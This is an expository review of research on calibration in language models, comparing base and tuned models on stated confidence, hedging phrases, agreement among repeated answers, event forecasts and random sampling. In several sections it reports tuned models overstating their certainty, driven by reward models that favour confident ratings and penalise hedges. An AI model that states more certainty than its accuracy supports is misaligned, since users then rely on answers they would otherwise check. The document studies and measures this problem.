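Two forecasting studies do include base models, although they sample continuations of a series of numbers instead of asking models to state ranges. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) found that the chat versions of Llama 2 typically had larger errors than the base versions of the same size. GPT-4 was also much worse calibrated than GPT-3 on random series, which the study attributes partly to RLHF and partly to the way GPT-4's numbers had to be formatted. But GPT-4 is a different model,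 not a tuned version of GPT-3.

*Context is Key* (2024) also found that instruction tuning generally made such forecasts worse, though not for Mixtral-8x7B. Larger errors or worse scores don't show that the distributions became narrower. The task also favors base models, whose only training is to continue text.

Searches found no study that compared the ranges a base model and its tuned version state for the same questions. A tester could run one by showing both models the same worked examples, each with a question and a 90% range. The examples would need ranges of many widths, because a base model may copy the widths it sees instead of judging how uncertain it should be.

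## Testing the percentages that models state

In a range test, the tester sets the probability and the model gives the values. The tester can also ask the model for a probability, either that its own answer is correct or that some event will happen. Stated confidence in answers is one of the few areas where researchers have tested the same model before and after preference fine-tuning.

### Too many statements near 0% and 100%

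To see whether a model is too certain, the tester needs both the reliability diagram and the number of statements in each group.

| Stated probability | Statements | Average stated | Turned out true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 80 | 3% | 12 (15%) |
| 10% to 90% | 40 | 50% | 20 (50%) |
| 90% to 100% | 80 | 97% | 68 (85%) |

In the diagram, the left-hand point lies above the diagonal and the right-hand point lies below it. These departures from the diagonal affect 160 of the 200 statements. In the top group, a calibrated model would have been wrong about 2.4 times, give or take 1.5, but this one was wrong 12 times. Most of the percentages in that group should have been nearer to 85%.

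If 78 of the 80 claims had turned out true, the model's high percentages would have been justified, so a cluster at the top isn't a fault in itself. When the percentage is the model's confidence in its chosen answer, only the upper end of the diagram matters much, because the favored answer to a four-option question should never have less than 25%.

### Before and after preference fine-tuning

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two pairs of open models. One model in each pair had been through SFT only, and the other had also had preference fine-tuning. The preference fine-tuning was DPO for Tulu-2-7B and RLHF for Llama3-8B, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT-only models gave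 a broad spread of ratings, while the preference-tuned models mostly gave ratings at the top of the scale.

They then ran PPO themselves on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions. They conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their figures are less clear. For Llama3-8B, the expected calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, it rose slightly in some comparisons and fell slightly in others.

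Expected calibration error can fall while confidence rises, if accuracy rises faster. When a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. If Llama3-8B was overconfident in every group, its average confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The SFT model was already very overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 72% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 93%.

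The prompts in those PPO runs never included a request for a confidence rating, so the training could not reward a high one. In another version, Leng and colleagues added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the ordinary reward. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The last column uses the same assumption.

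| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | about 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | about 94% |
| PPO with requests for ratings | 77.5% | 0.222 | nearly 100% |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | about 89% |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | about 82% |

When the training prompts asked for confidence ratings, the model's stated confidence became useless. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it got 10.46% right and had a calibration error of 0.8954. The accuracy and the error add up to exactly 1, so the model almost certainly gave the top rating every time. Mistral-7B changed in the same direction, but much less. This is the best evidence here that preference fine-tuning can cause overconfidence in stated percentages, and it suggests that the effect depends on whether the training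 prompts ask for confidence.

### Why the reward favored confidence

Leng and colleagues traced the effect to the reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and attached made-up confidence ratings. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy rated 7 to 10 than to the copy rated 0 to 3, even when people had rejected the answer. The reward model that Leng and colleagues used to train Llama3-8B had the same bias.

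They tried two remedies. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. The other left the reward model alone and changed the calculation. It removes the rating from the answer, scores the bare answer as *r*, and computes

reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5),

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer that scores 1 below the average, the signs are reversed.

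The adjusted reward cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA by almost three quarters without reducing accuracy. On two tests of general chat quality, the model scored slightly lower than with ordinary PPO. The adjusted reward mostly lowered the model's confidence in all its answers and did not improve how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher rating about 58% of the time under both rewards, where chance is 50%. On GSM8K without written reasoning, the model trained with the adjusted reward was still right only about 10% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.80.

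The adjusted reward isn't a proper scoring rule either. It is linear in *s*, so the best policy is to state 100% whenever the answer will probably beat the average and 0% otherwise. It improved calibration only because training stopped well before the model reached that policy.

Later methods avoid this problem. *CALIBER* (2026) describes one that adds a Brier score for the stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer. Even then, the stated confidence can stay clustered. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence levels that the model already tries, so a model that nearly always states 95% gets little training on 60%. Adding a round of SFT on more varied confidence levels beforehand improved calibration with all five training methods the paper tested.

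### Hedging in words

Most users never ask for a percentage and instead judge a model's confidence from phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted these phrases in models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the SFT model hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. The Llama 2 chat models also reversed their base models' pattern, but they had been through both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't show which stage caused the reversal.

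Counting how often a model expresses certainty or doubt doesn't measure calibration, since a model that knows more should hedge less. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine tuned models on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts. Answers that expressed certainty were right only 53% of the time, but hedged answers were right 32% of the time, so the phrases carried some information about accuracy.

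They then looked for the cause in four of the datasets used to train an open reward model. Human raters did not favor expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). Hedges were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%), and in direct comparisons hedged answers won less often than either confident or plain ones. The reward model had learned an exaggerated version of the raters' preferences, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges.

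The raters may have had good reasons, since people hedge when they know less and the hedged answers may have been worse. Unlike Leng and colleagues' test, this comparison did not hold the answer fixed. Answer quality is a less plausible explanation for the reward model's scores, because Zhou and colleagues gave the model only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no answer after it.

Training a model to drop its hedges still makes it sound more certain. In one experiment, 25 people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that began with an expression of certainty. When an answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

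Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to another incentive, which doesn't involve raters. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so training a model for benchmark scores rewards guessing.

### Stated confidence compared with repeated answers

A preference-tuned model's stated confidence may still be the best guide to its uncertainty. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five RLHF models on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared each model's stated probabilities with the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Most of the developers did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the answer probabilities by asking each question ten times and using the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The table gives GPT-4's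 calibration errors.

| Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten repeated answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets, perhaps because the model had to divide its probability among alternatives. People also become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong.

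Repeated answers sometimes gave better confidence estimates than stated probabilities. With a single guess, Claude 1's stated probabilities were worse than its repeated answers on science questions (0.265 against 0.216). On trivia, GPT-4's repeated answers had a slightly better Brier score than its stated probabilities after Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to each. The Claude models also ran with a top-p of 0.7, which discards rare answers and would make their repeated answers look too alike regardless of training.

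These results are compatible with Leng and colleagues' because stated confidence can be too high and still be closer to the model's actual accuracy than the share of repeated answers is. Tian and colleagues show that a model whose answers hardly vary may still be able to report some of its uncertainty. They tested stated confidence only in finished models, so they can't show whether RLHF raised it.

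More recent work on models' internal activations supports this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more overconfident than their base models when they state their confidence. It also identifies a direction in the base model's activations that corresponds to confidence. In all three model families it tested, adding this direction to the tuned model's activations raised or lowered the confidence the model stated. So the base model's representation of confidence survived tuning, and part of the problem may be how tuned models turn that representation into a number.

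### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. These averages depend heavily on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

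Psychologists have long observed this *hard-easy effect* in people. Some of it is a statistical artefact. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, questions that a tester calls hard because many answers were wrong will show overconfidence, and easy ones will show underconfidence. To avoid this, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which the difficulty of each question is known in advance. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess.

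On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance that a guess was within one year, when the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The stated percentages rose with the true probability, but by far too little, so lowering all of them would make the 20-year estimates less accurate.

The five models sold as reasoning models did much better than the six chat models.

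| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Percentages that were multiples of 5 | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The last row gives the share of stated percentages that were multiples of 5, which reflects how finely the models graded their confidence. If a model used every whole percentage equally often, that share would be about 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close, at 18.0%, while four of the chat models gave only multiples of 5. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point that the best achievable probability fell.

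The reasoning models had also been extensively fine-tuned, so heavy fine-tuning does not always produce overconfident percentages. But these are released models that differ in size and age as well as training, and the life tables may have been in their training text. The closest to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. Their calibration errors were 0.124 and 0.031, respectively. Neither result shows how the base model would have done.

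### Probabilities of future events

A model's tendency to defend its own answer matters less when it forecasts an event, because it isn't judging an answer it gave. The research on event forecasts covers only finished models, and the calibration results differ a lot between tests.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. About 75% were. DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the base rate. A standard recalibration that moved the extreme forecasts away from 0% and 100% improved its score to 0.148, so the model had useful information but stated it with far too much certainty.

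DeepSeek's certainty was also unstable. It forecast each of a subset of 150 trials six times, and for 21% of those trials its answers jumped between 0% and 100%. A single answer of 0% or 100% implies a distribution with no width, but the six answers combined would give a wide one.

The other three models (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini) had much better Brier scores, between 0.101 and 0.130. Their average forecasts were too low, at 66% to 71%. This shows a bias toward predicting failure, but not that their probabilities were too extreme.

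*CHAIN* (2026), which proposes a new forecasting method, reports part of a Brier decomposition for a model asked directly for probabilities. The average Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Miscalibration accounted for 0.045 of that score, so perfect recalibration would have brought it to about 0.208. In the worst of ten groups, the stated probability differed from the observed frequency by 39 percentage points. The decomposition doesn't show the direction of the errors.

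Other tests found good calibration. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets on the same events. All five models in its main comparison had lower expected calibration errors than the market. Their Brier scores were between 0.18 and 0.22, and the leading commercial models' scores were similar to the market's. A forecaster that is better calibrated but has the same Brier score must be worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. On those questions, the models' main problem was limited knowledge rather than overconfidence.

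### What contest scores can settle

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024, so it is becoming less reliable. On Metaculus, professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

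An overconfident forecaster and a calibrated one can get the same Brier score, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. The tuned model in the earlier Brier example states 90% and 10% when 80% and 20% would be right, and it scores 0.17. A calibrated forecaster with slightly less information, who states 78% and 22%, also scores 0.17.

The scores limit how overconfident the bots could have been. Metaculus multiplies a logarithmic score by 100, so a forecaster who states 99% whenever the right probability is 90% scores about 14 points per question lower, on average, than a calibrated forecaster with the same information. The bots could have been that overconfident throughout only if they also knew much more than the professionals.

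Results from the spring 2026 contest weakly suggest that the bots were more cautious than the professionals. Metaculus reports that the professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals could have produced this pattern by forecasting more boldly, since under a logarithmic score a bolder forecaster usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. The pattern could also arise if the bots had better information on a few questions. The spring analysis includes a histogram of the score differences but no reliability diagram, which would help to decide between these explanations.

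Contest entries also differ from raw models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* page, most winners combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it at a minimum and a maximum, which would hide overconfidence in the underlying model. The difference may not be large, though. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized systems.

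Near-parity is therefore strong evidence against the claim that tuned models must forecast badly. It can't show how tuning affected their probabilities, because neither contest's results include scores for the same systems using untuned models.

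## Testing the confidence implied by answer probabilities

A model's answers imply a level of confidence even when the model doesn't state one. On a multiple-choice question, the implied confidence is the token probability of the option the model chose. On an open-ended question that the model answers repeatedly, it is the share of answers that match the most common one. Testers can measure both in base models, which may not respond sensibly when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, so comparisons before and after fine-tuning are easiest to find for these measures.

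### Early comparisons on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to those letters were close to how often the options were correct, even on TruthfulQA. But when the last option was replaced with "none of the above", the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and its calibration became much worse.

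Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on RLHF-tuned versions of these models. The tuned models' probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different sets of questions. On a question with two options, that temperature turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. It never changes which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. Since one setting worked on all three sets, RLHF had probably sharpened the probabilities without destroying the information in them. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

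OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, the calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the increase. But OpenAI gave no result for a version with SFT alone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

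Both errors look small partly because OpenAI's diagrams include the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option 97% and the other three 1% each, but is right only 85% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy is 12 points for the chosen option and 4 points for each of the others, which are correct 5% of the time on average. The calibration error is 0.12 for chosen answers but half that, 0.06, when averaged over all four options. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, its error on chosen answers after post-training would have been about 0.15.

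### Supervised or preference fine-tuning?

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to find out which stage was responsible. For SFT, it used either Alpaca, whose instructions and answers were generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which was written by volunteers. It then compared token probabilities with accuracy on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and MMLU.

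SFT generally made calibration worse, and the harm almost always grew with each pass through the data. Training on Alpaca did the most harm, perhaps because its examples are more alike. The harm was much smaller with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to its calibration. They conclude that RLHF helps to maintain calibration, but their experiment shows only that a mild form of RLHF did little additional damage to one small model. SFT had already damaged that model's calibration. They also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which may have limited the harm there too, and GPT-4 ranked the answers in place of people.

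In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions on seven tasks. The tuned versions had larger calibration errors at every size. In the 7-billion-parameter models, confidence rose at each tuning stage they tested, whether or not accuracy improved. The best temperature could differ greatly between tasks, so a temperature of 2.5 is not a universal correction.

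The same study identified a way in which multiple-choice tests can exaggerate the effect of tuning. The probability of a letter is a product:

P(B) = P(the answer starts with a letter) × P(B, if it starts with a letter).

Suppose a base model starts its answer with a letter only 40% of the time, and picks B in 70% of those cases. The token probability of B is then 28%. A tester who took 28% as the model's confidence would find the model far too cautious, and a tuned model that always starts with a letter would seem much more confident. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 100% recovers the 70%. Worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect. With five examples, the larger base models were well calibrated, but the tuned models remained overconfident.

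He et al. then tried to teach a model the answer format without changing its confidence. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers such as "(A)". In one version, only the opening bracket counted toward the training loss. The model learned the format, and on MMLU it was about as well calibrated without examples in the prompt as the base model was with them. When the letter counted too, the model became overconfident on MMLU. So SFT alone can cause overconfidence, at least when the training data cover only one narrow task.

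### Agreement among 50 answers

Multiple-choice tests give the model all the alternatives, which most users don't. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models on open-ended questions instead. They asked each question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 answers mean Paris, ten mean Rome and five mean Berlin, the model's answer counts as Paris and its confidence as 70%.

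The math questions came from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, a harder set of mostly competition-level problems. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the latter of which is difficult even for GPT-4o. The models were base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Altogether, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations.

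Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as single-word ones. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that base models' predictions are too spread out, because that finding concerned long passages, in which odd tokens accumulate. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated. They were usually overconfident, so their repeated answers agreed with each other more often than they were right.

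Most of those tuned models had gone through several kinds of training. To separate the stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models of one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was clearly the worst calibrated, while the SFT model was closer to the base model. This is the most direct evidence here that preference fine-tuning can damage the calibration of repeated answers. However, it comes from a single lineage, and calibration error alone doesn't separate the effect of answers becoming more alike from the effect of a change in accuracy.

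The comparisons agree that finished chat models tend to be overconfident, but not on which stage is to blame.

| Comparison | Measure | After SFT | After preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Option probabilities | Not reported | Poor calibration, largely fixed by a temperature of 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Option probabilities | Not reported | Error of 0.074, against 0.007 for the base model |
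| Zhu and colleagues | Token probabilities | Worse calibration | No significant further change |
| He and colleagues | Option probabilities | Higher confidence | Higher confidence |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Agreement among 50 answers | Closer to the base model | Clearly the worst calibration |

### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Base models are calibrated on open questions, which is surprising because their training never compares agreement with accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration with an argument about the log loss.

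Suppose a model is overconfident in a simple way. On questions where 70% of its answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its average loss by following a rule: whenever agreement is 70%, reduce the probability of every wording of the most common answer by one seventh, and increase the probability of everything else by one third. Agreement on those questions falls to 60%, and the average log loss falls by

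0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

The different wordings of an answer keep their relative probabilities, so they don't affect the result. A simple rule of this kind would therefore lower a miscalibrated model's loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if no such rule would lower the loss, the model's agreement is perfectly calibrated.

The next step assumes that base training leaves no easily learned way to lower the log loss, though the model may still fall short of the best possible. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower this loss, so it should find any improvement that is easy to learn. Mathematicians have proved only a weaker version of this assumption.

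Such a rule is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, though it doesn't have to identify the right answer. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five Qwen2.5 base models. They used LoRA to train each model to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, how often it would reach each final answer. When these predictions were accurate, the model was well calibrated. The predictions were least accurate, and calibration was poor, when the model had to predict the result of step-by-step reasoning. These results support the theory, but they cover 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one dataset.

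The argument covers only the most common answer. A model whose most common answer makes up 70% of its samples and is right 70% of the time could still divide the other 30% badly among the remaining answers, for example by never producing a rare answer that is sometimes correct. Calibration in this sense therefore doesn't prove that the whole distribution has the right width.

SFT also uses the log loss, so the argument should apply to it, provided the test questions resemble the training examples. But the argument depends on the loss on new text, and developers of base models usually stop training before that loss starts to rise. Zhu and colleagues trained for three passes over a small set of examples. A model can keep lowering its loss on repeated examples by memorizing them, while becoming too confident on new questions. This may be why SFT did more harm in their experiment than in the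 Mistral lineage.

### Why preference training carries no such guarantee

A change that lowers the log loss can also lower the reward. With one point per correct answer, as in the heads-and-tails example, the average reward is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer. Suppose the questions on which the most common answer is right 60% of the time have only two possible answers. Lowering agreement from 70% to 60% would correct the overconfidence but reduce the average reward from 0.54 to 0.52, so training to increase the reward would tend to raise agreement instead.

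In RLHF, the incentive is similar when the reward model tends to give correct answers higher scores. Nakkiran and colleagues note that DPO's loss isn't a proper scoring rule either, so their argument doesn't cover DPO.

RLVR has the same weakness, even though it doesn't use preferences. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues point out that its standard right-or-wrong reward does not penalize a model for being confident when it is wrong. Overconfidence in a model trained with both RLVR and preference fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that preference fine-tuning in particular is the cause.

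The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that calibration must fail, and Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory leaves room for calibrated tuned models.

### Models that are underconfident

Base models became underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 final answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. For example, if 30 runs end in 18 and slips lead the other 20 to various other numbers, the model's confidence counts as 60%, even though 18 is almost certainly correct. Base models were not underconfident on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately.

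The 60% figure is a fair estimate for someone who runs the model once on such problems, because they get the right answer about 60% of the time. It is too low only for someone who runs the model 50 times and takes the most common answer.

Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. Part of the reason may be that high accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. However similar a model's answers are, its average confidence can be at most five points too high if its most common answer is right 95% of the time, but up to 60 points too high if that answer is right 40% of the time. A test with only easy questions could therefore miss a severe loss of variety in a model's answers.

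### When agreement measures uncertainty about the answer

The share of matching answers is a sensible measure of uncertainty only when a question has one correct answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the counterexample of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A composite number is a whole number above 1 that isn't prime, and there are 74 in that range. A model that could list all of them could give 50 correct answers with hardly any agreement. Even a model that couldn't recognize primes and picked numbers from the range at random would be right about three quarters of the time.

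The grouping by meaning has to be accurate too. Nakkiran and colleagues used another language model to group the factual answers, so their results depend partly on that model's accuracy.

The questions should also resemble the model's training text. A base model learns how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true. If most texts repeat a misconception, the model may repeat it in nearly every run, and the high agreement will be weak evidence of accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this problem on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on the same questions when the prompt listed the answer options, so the format may matter here as well.

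A model's answers may agree with each other because the prompt reveals what the user thinks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that RLHF can make models adjust their confidence to match a user's beliefs. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's Rome" and the model answers "Rome" 50 times, those answers may reflect the hint more than the model's knowledge.

Sampling has to use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 to leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering either could make a calibrated model seem overconfident.

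Finally, the tester needs enough runs, because the share of the most common answer is too high on average in small samples. If a model is split evenly between two answers, one will usually lead by chance. The leader's average share is about 62% with ten runs, the number Tian and colleagues used, and about 56% with 50. This bias doesn't arise for a tuned model that gives the same answer every time. With only a few runs, the tester will therefore overestimate the base model's confidence and underestimate how much fine-tuning raised it.

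## Testing sampled outcomes against known distributions

For random devices such as coins and dice, a tester can compare a model's repeated answers with the correct frequencies. Surveys are harder, because it isn't always clear whose answers the model should match.

### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until each version of the model had given 1,500 valid answers. They tested the base model and four tuned versions, each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One tuned version was Meta's chat model. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe, and had been through SFT alone, SFT and DPO, or SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning.

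A true random generator would give each number about 136 times. The base model's counts were less even, and 7 was already its most common answer. The tuned versions gave far more 7s, and their chi-squared statistics against a uniform distribution were about ten times the base model's or more. Of the four tuned versions, the SFT version was the least skewed and Meta's chat model was the most skewed, giving 7 most of the time. Larger models were less uniform than smaller ones, with or without tuning.

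Raising the temperature didn't close the gap either. For the smaller tuned models, West and Potts raised the temperature until the first token's probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the added spread went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

Models other than Llama show the same pattern. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and in every pair the tuned model's outputs were less uniform than the base model's. When the range was 1 to 10, the tuned models produced 7 most often in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition.

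Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the totals more even, but the tuned versions repeated numbers too rarely. Ten random draws from 11 numbers usually contain about three repeats, and the chance of no repeats is 11 × 10 × … × 2 / 11¹⁰, or about 0.15%. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, while those from every tuned version most often had none. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tulu versions had more uniform totals than the base model, so a tester who checked only the totals would have ranked them as better generators.

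### Games that reward unpredictability

In rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, the safest strategy against a well-informed opponent is to choose each option with equal probability. West and Potts had the models play against a program that read their token probabilities and countered the most likely move. The program wins whenever the model makes that move, so the model's loss rate is roughly the average probability of its most likely move.

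| Share of rounds lost | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33% | 33% | 14% | 14% |
| Base model | 48% | 49% | 33% | 25% |
| SFT | 51% | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| SFT and DPO | 58% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 61% | 56% | 78% | 67% |
| Meta's chat model | 58% | 67% | 57% | 69% |

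SFT made little difference in rock-paper-scissors but a large one in hide-and-seek. The DPO version lost more often than the SFT version in all four columns, which is fairly good evidence that preference fine-tuning made the model more predictable. The final round of reinforcement learning had only a small additional effect.

### Giving the model the right percentages

When a prompt asks only for a random number, the model has to infer the distribution. Jang and colleagues stated the distribution in the prompt instead. They called GPT-4o 200 times for each target distribution, at temperature 1.

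| Percentages in the prompt | Percentages in GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 100, 0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 98, 2, 1 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When the researchers reversed the first target to 30/70, GPT-4o switched from giving option A 200 times to giving option B 200 times. So the percentages only affected which option it gave every time.

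For the last row of the table, the total variation distance is

½(|1 − 0.40| + |0 − 0.30| + |0 − 0.15| + |0 − 0.10| + |0 − 0.05|) = ½(0.60 + 0.60) = 0.60.

If a model gives the same answer every time, the distance is 1 minus that answer's correct probability. The distance is therefore 0.30 on the 70/30 target if the model repeats the more likely answer, and 0.80 on an even choice among five options. Averages over several targets are comparable only if the targets are the same.

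No temperature that OpenAI allows would correct the 70/30 case. The natural log of the ratio between the two options' token probabilities was 14.75. Sampling divides this number by the temperature, and a 70/30 split requires a result of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's maximum is 2, at which the less likely option would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls.

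Other commercial chat models differ a lot from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave the likelier option every time, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave the likelier option in 77% of calls, close to the correct 70%, and its most common number made up only 11% of its answers. So extensive fine-tuning doesn't always make a model repeat a single answer, but without the matching base models, nobody can tell how much any of these models changed.

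### Base and tuned models on the same targets

Jang and colleagues therefore tested three open model families. The five target distributions were an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven choices among five options. The table gives the average distance from the target.

| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
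| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Even perfect random draws would average about 0.04, because 200 draws rarely match the target distribution exactly. A model that gave the most likely option every time would average 0.54, the same as the tuned Qwen model.

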